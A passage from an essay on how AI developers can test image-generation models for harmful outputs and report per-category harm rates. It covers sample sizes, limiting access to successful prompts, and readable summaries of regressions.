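Following all nine conventions takes a much larger test than calculating a pooled rate. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 prompts per category, so a test of eleven categories needs about 4,700 prompts for each release. A large developer can probably afford to generate and judge that many images automatically. Human labels are harder to get. Checking the automatic judge takes roughly 100 harmful images per category, so people would have to find and label over a thousand, which is unpleasant work.

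Evaluators can limit the amount of testing by using the most prompts for the gravest harms and accepting wider intervals for the others. This doesn't distort a standardised rate, because its weights don't depend on the number of prompts. They can also reuse the judge's accuracy figures for several releases, as long as they check a small new sample each time. Many countries legally restrict even testing for sexual images of children, so a report may have to describe the safeguards for that category instead of giving a rate.

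A more serious objection is that attackers can use category rates to find where a model is weak. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results can help malicious users as well as legitimate ones. The risk is small for harms such as nudity and hate, since anyone can find the weak spots by trying a few dozen prompts. It is greater for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where testing takes expertise and one success could do enormous damage.

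The prompts are usually more dangerous to publish than the rates, because a list of successful prompts shows readers how to get harmful output. Publishing them also lets developers train on the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the category rates and counts but give the prompts and outputs only to approved researchers, as Friedrich and colleagues do with their images and labels. For the most severe harms, a developer can give the results to an independent tester first and publish them after fixing the problem.

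Leaving out a weak category offers less protection than it seems to. If a developer has reported results for hate in every previous release and then drops them, attackers will notice the missing row, though ordinary customers are less likely to.

### Making the results readable

A lay reader who sees in a table that release B has a hate rate of 35% may think that a third of all the images it produces are hateful. Counts with a description of the prompts are clearer, such as "Of 900 prompts written to produce hateful images, 315 did." The rate on safe prompts should appear nearby, because it is closer to what most users will see.

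Amironesei and Dunietz warn that detailed documents can overwhelm readers, particularly members of the public. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, or a format that shows more detail only to readers who ask for it. NIST's ARIA programme, which tests AI systems in varied realistic conditions, already organises its scores this way. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it combines them in a tree, so evaluators can start with a broad result and then look at the detail behind it.

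A top-level summary of harm rates can give the average and the worst change in two sentences. OpenAI could have summarised its results for GPT-5.2 Instant like this: "On difficult conversations, the average safety score was 91.6%, down from 92.2%. The score for mental health rose most, from 88.3% to 99.5%, and the score for hate fell most, from 89.7% to 80.2%." This is hardly longer than the summary OpenAI published, and it includes what got worse.

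A headline that reports the largest loss in any category should say when that loss is within the range of chance, because some category will nearly always have the largest loss even if the model hasn't changed. If several categories got worse by more than the margin, the headline should name all of them, since a developer could otherwise mention one regression and leave out the others.

A small developer that can't produce the full report can still publish four counts for each category: the number of prompts that produced harm with both releases, only with the old one, only with the new one, and with neither. In the sample report, the counts for hate are 270, 90, 45 and 495. Anyone can use these counts to calculate both releases' rates, the change and its interval, and to combine the categories with whatever weights they prefer.
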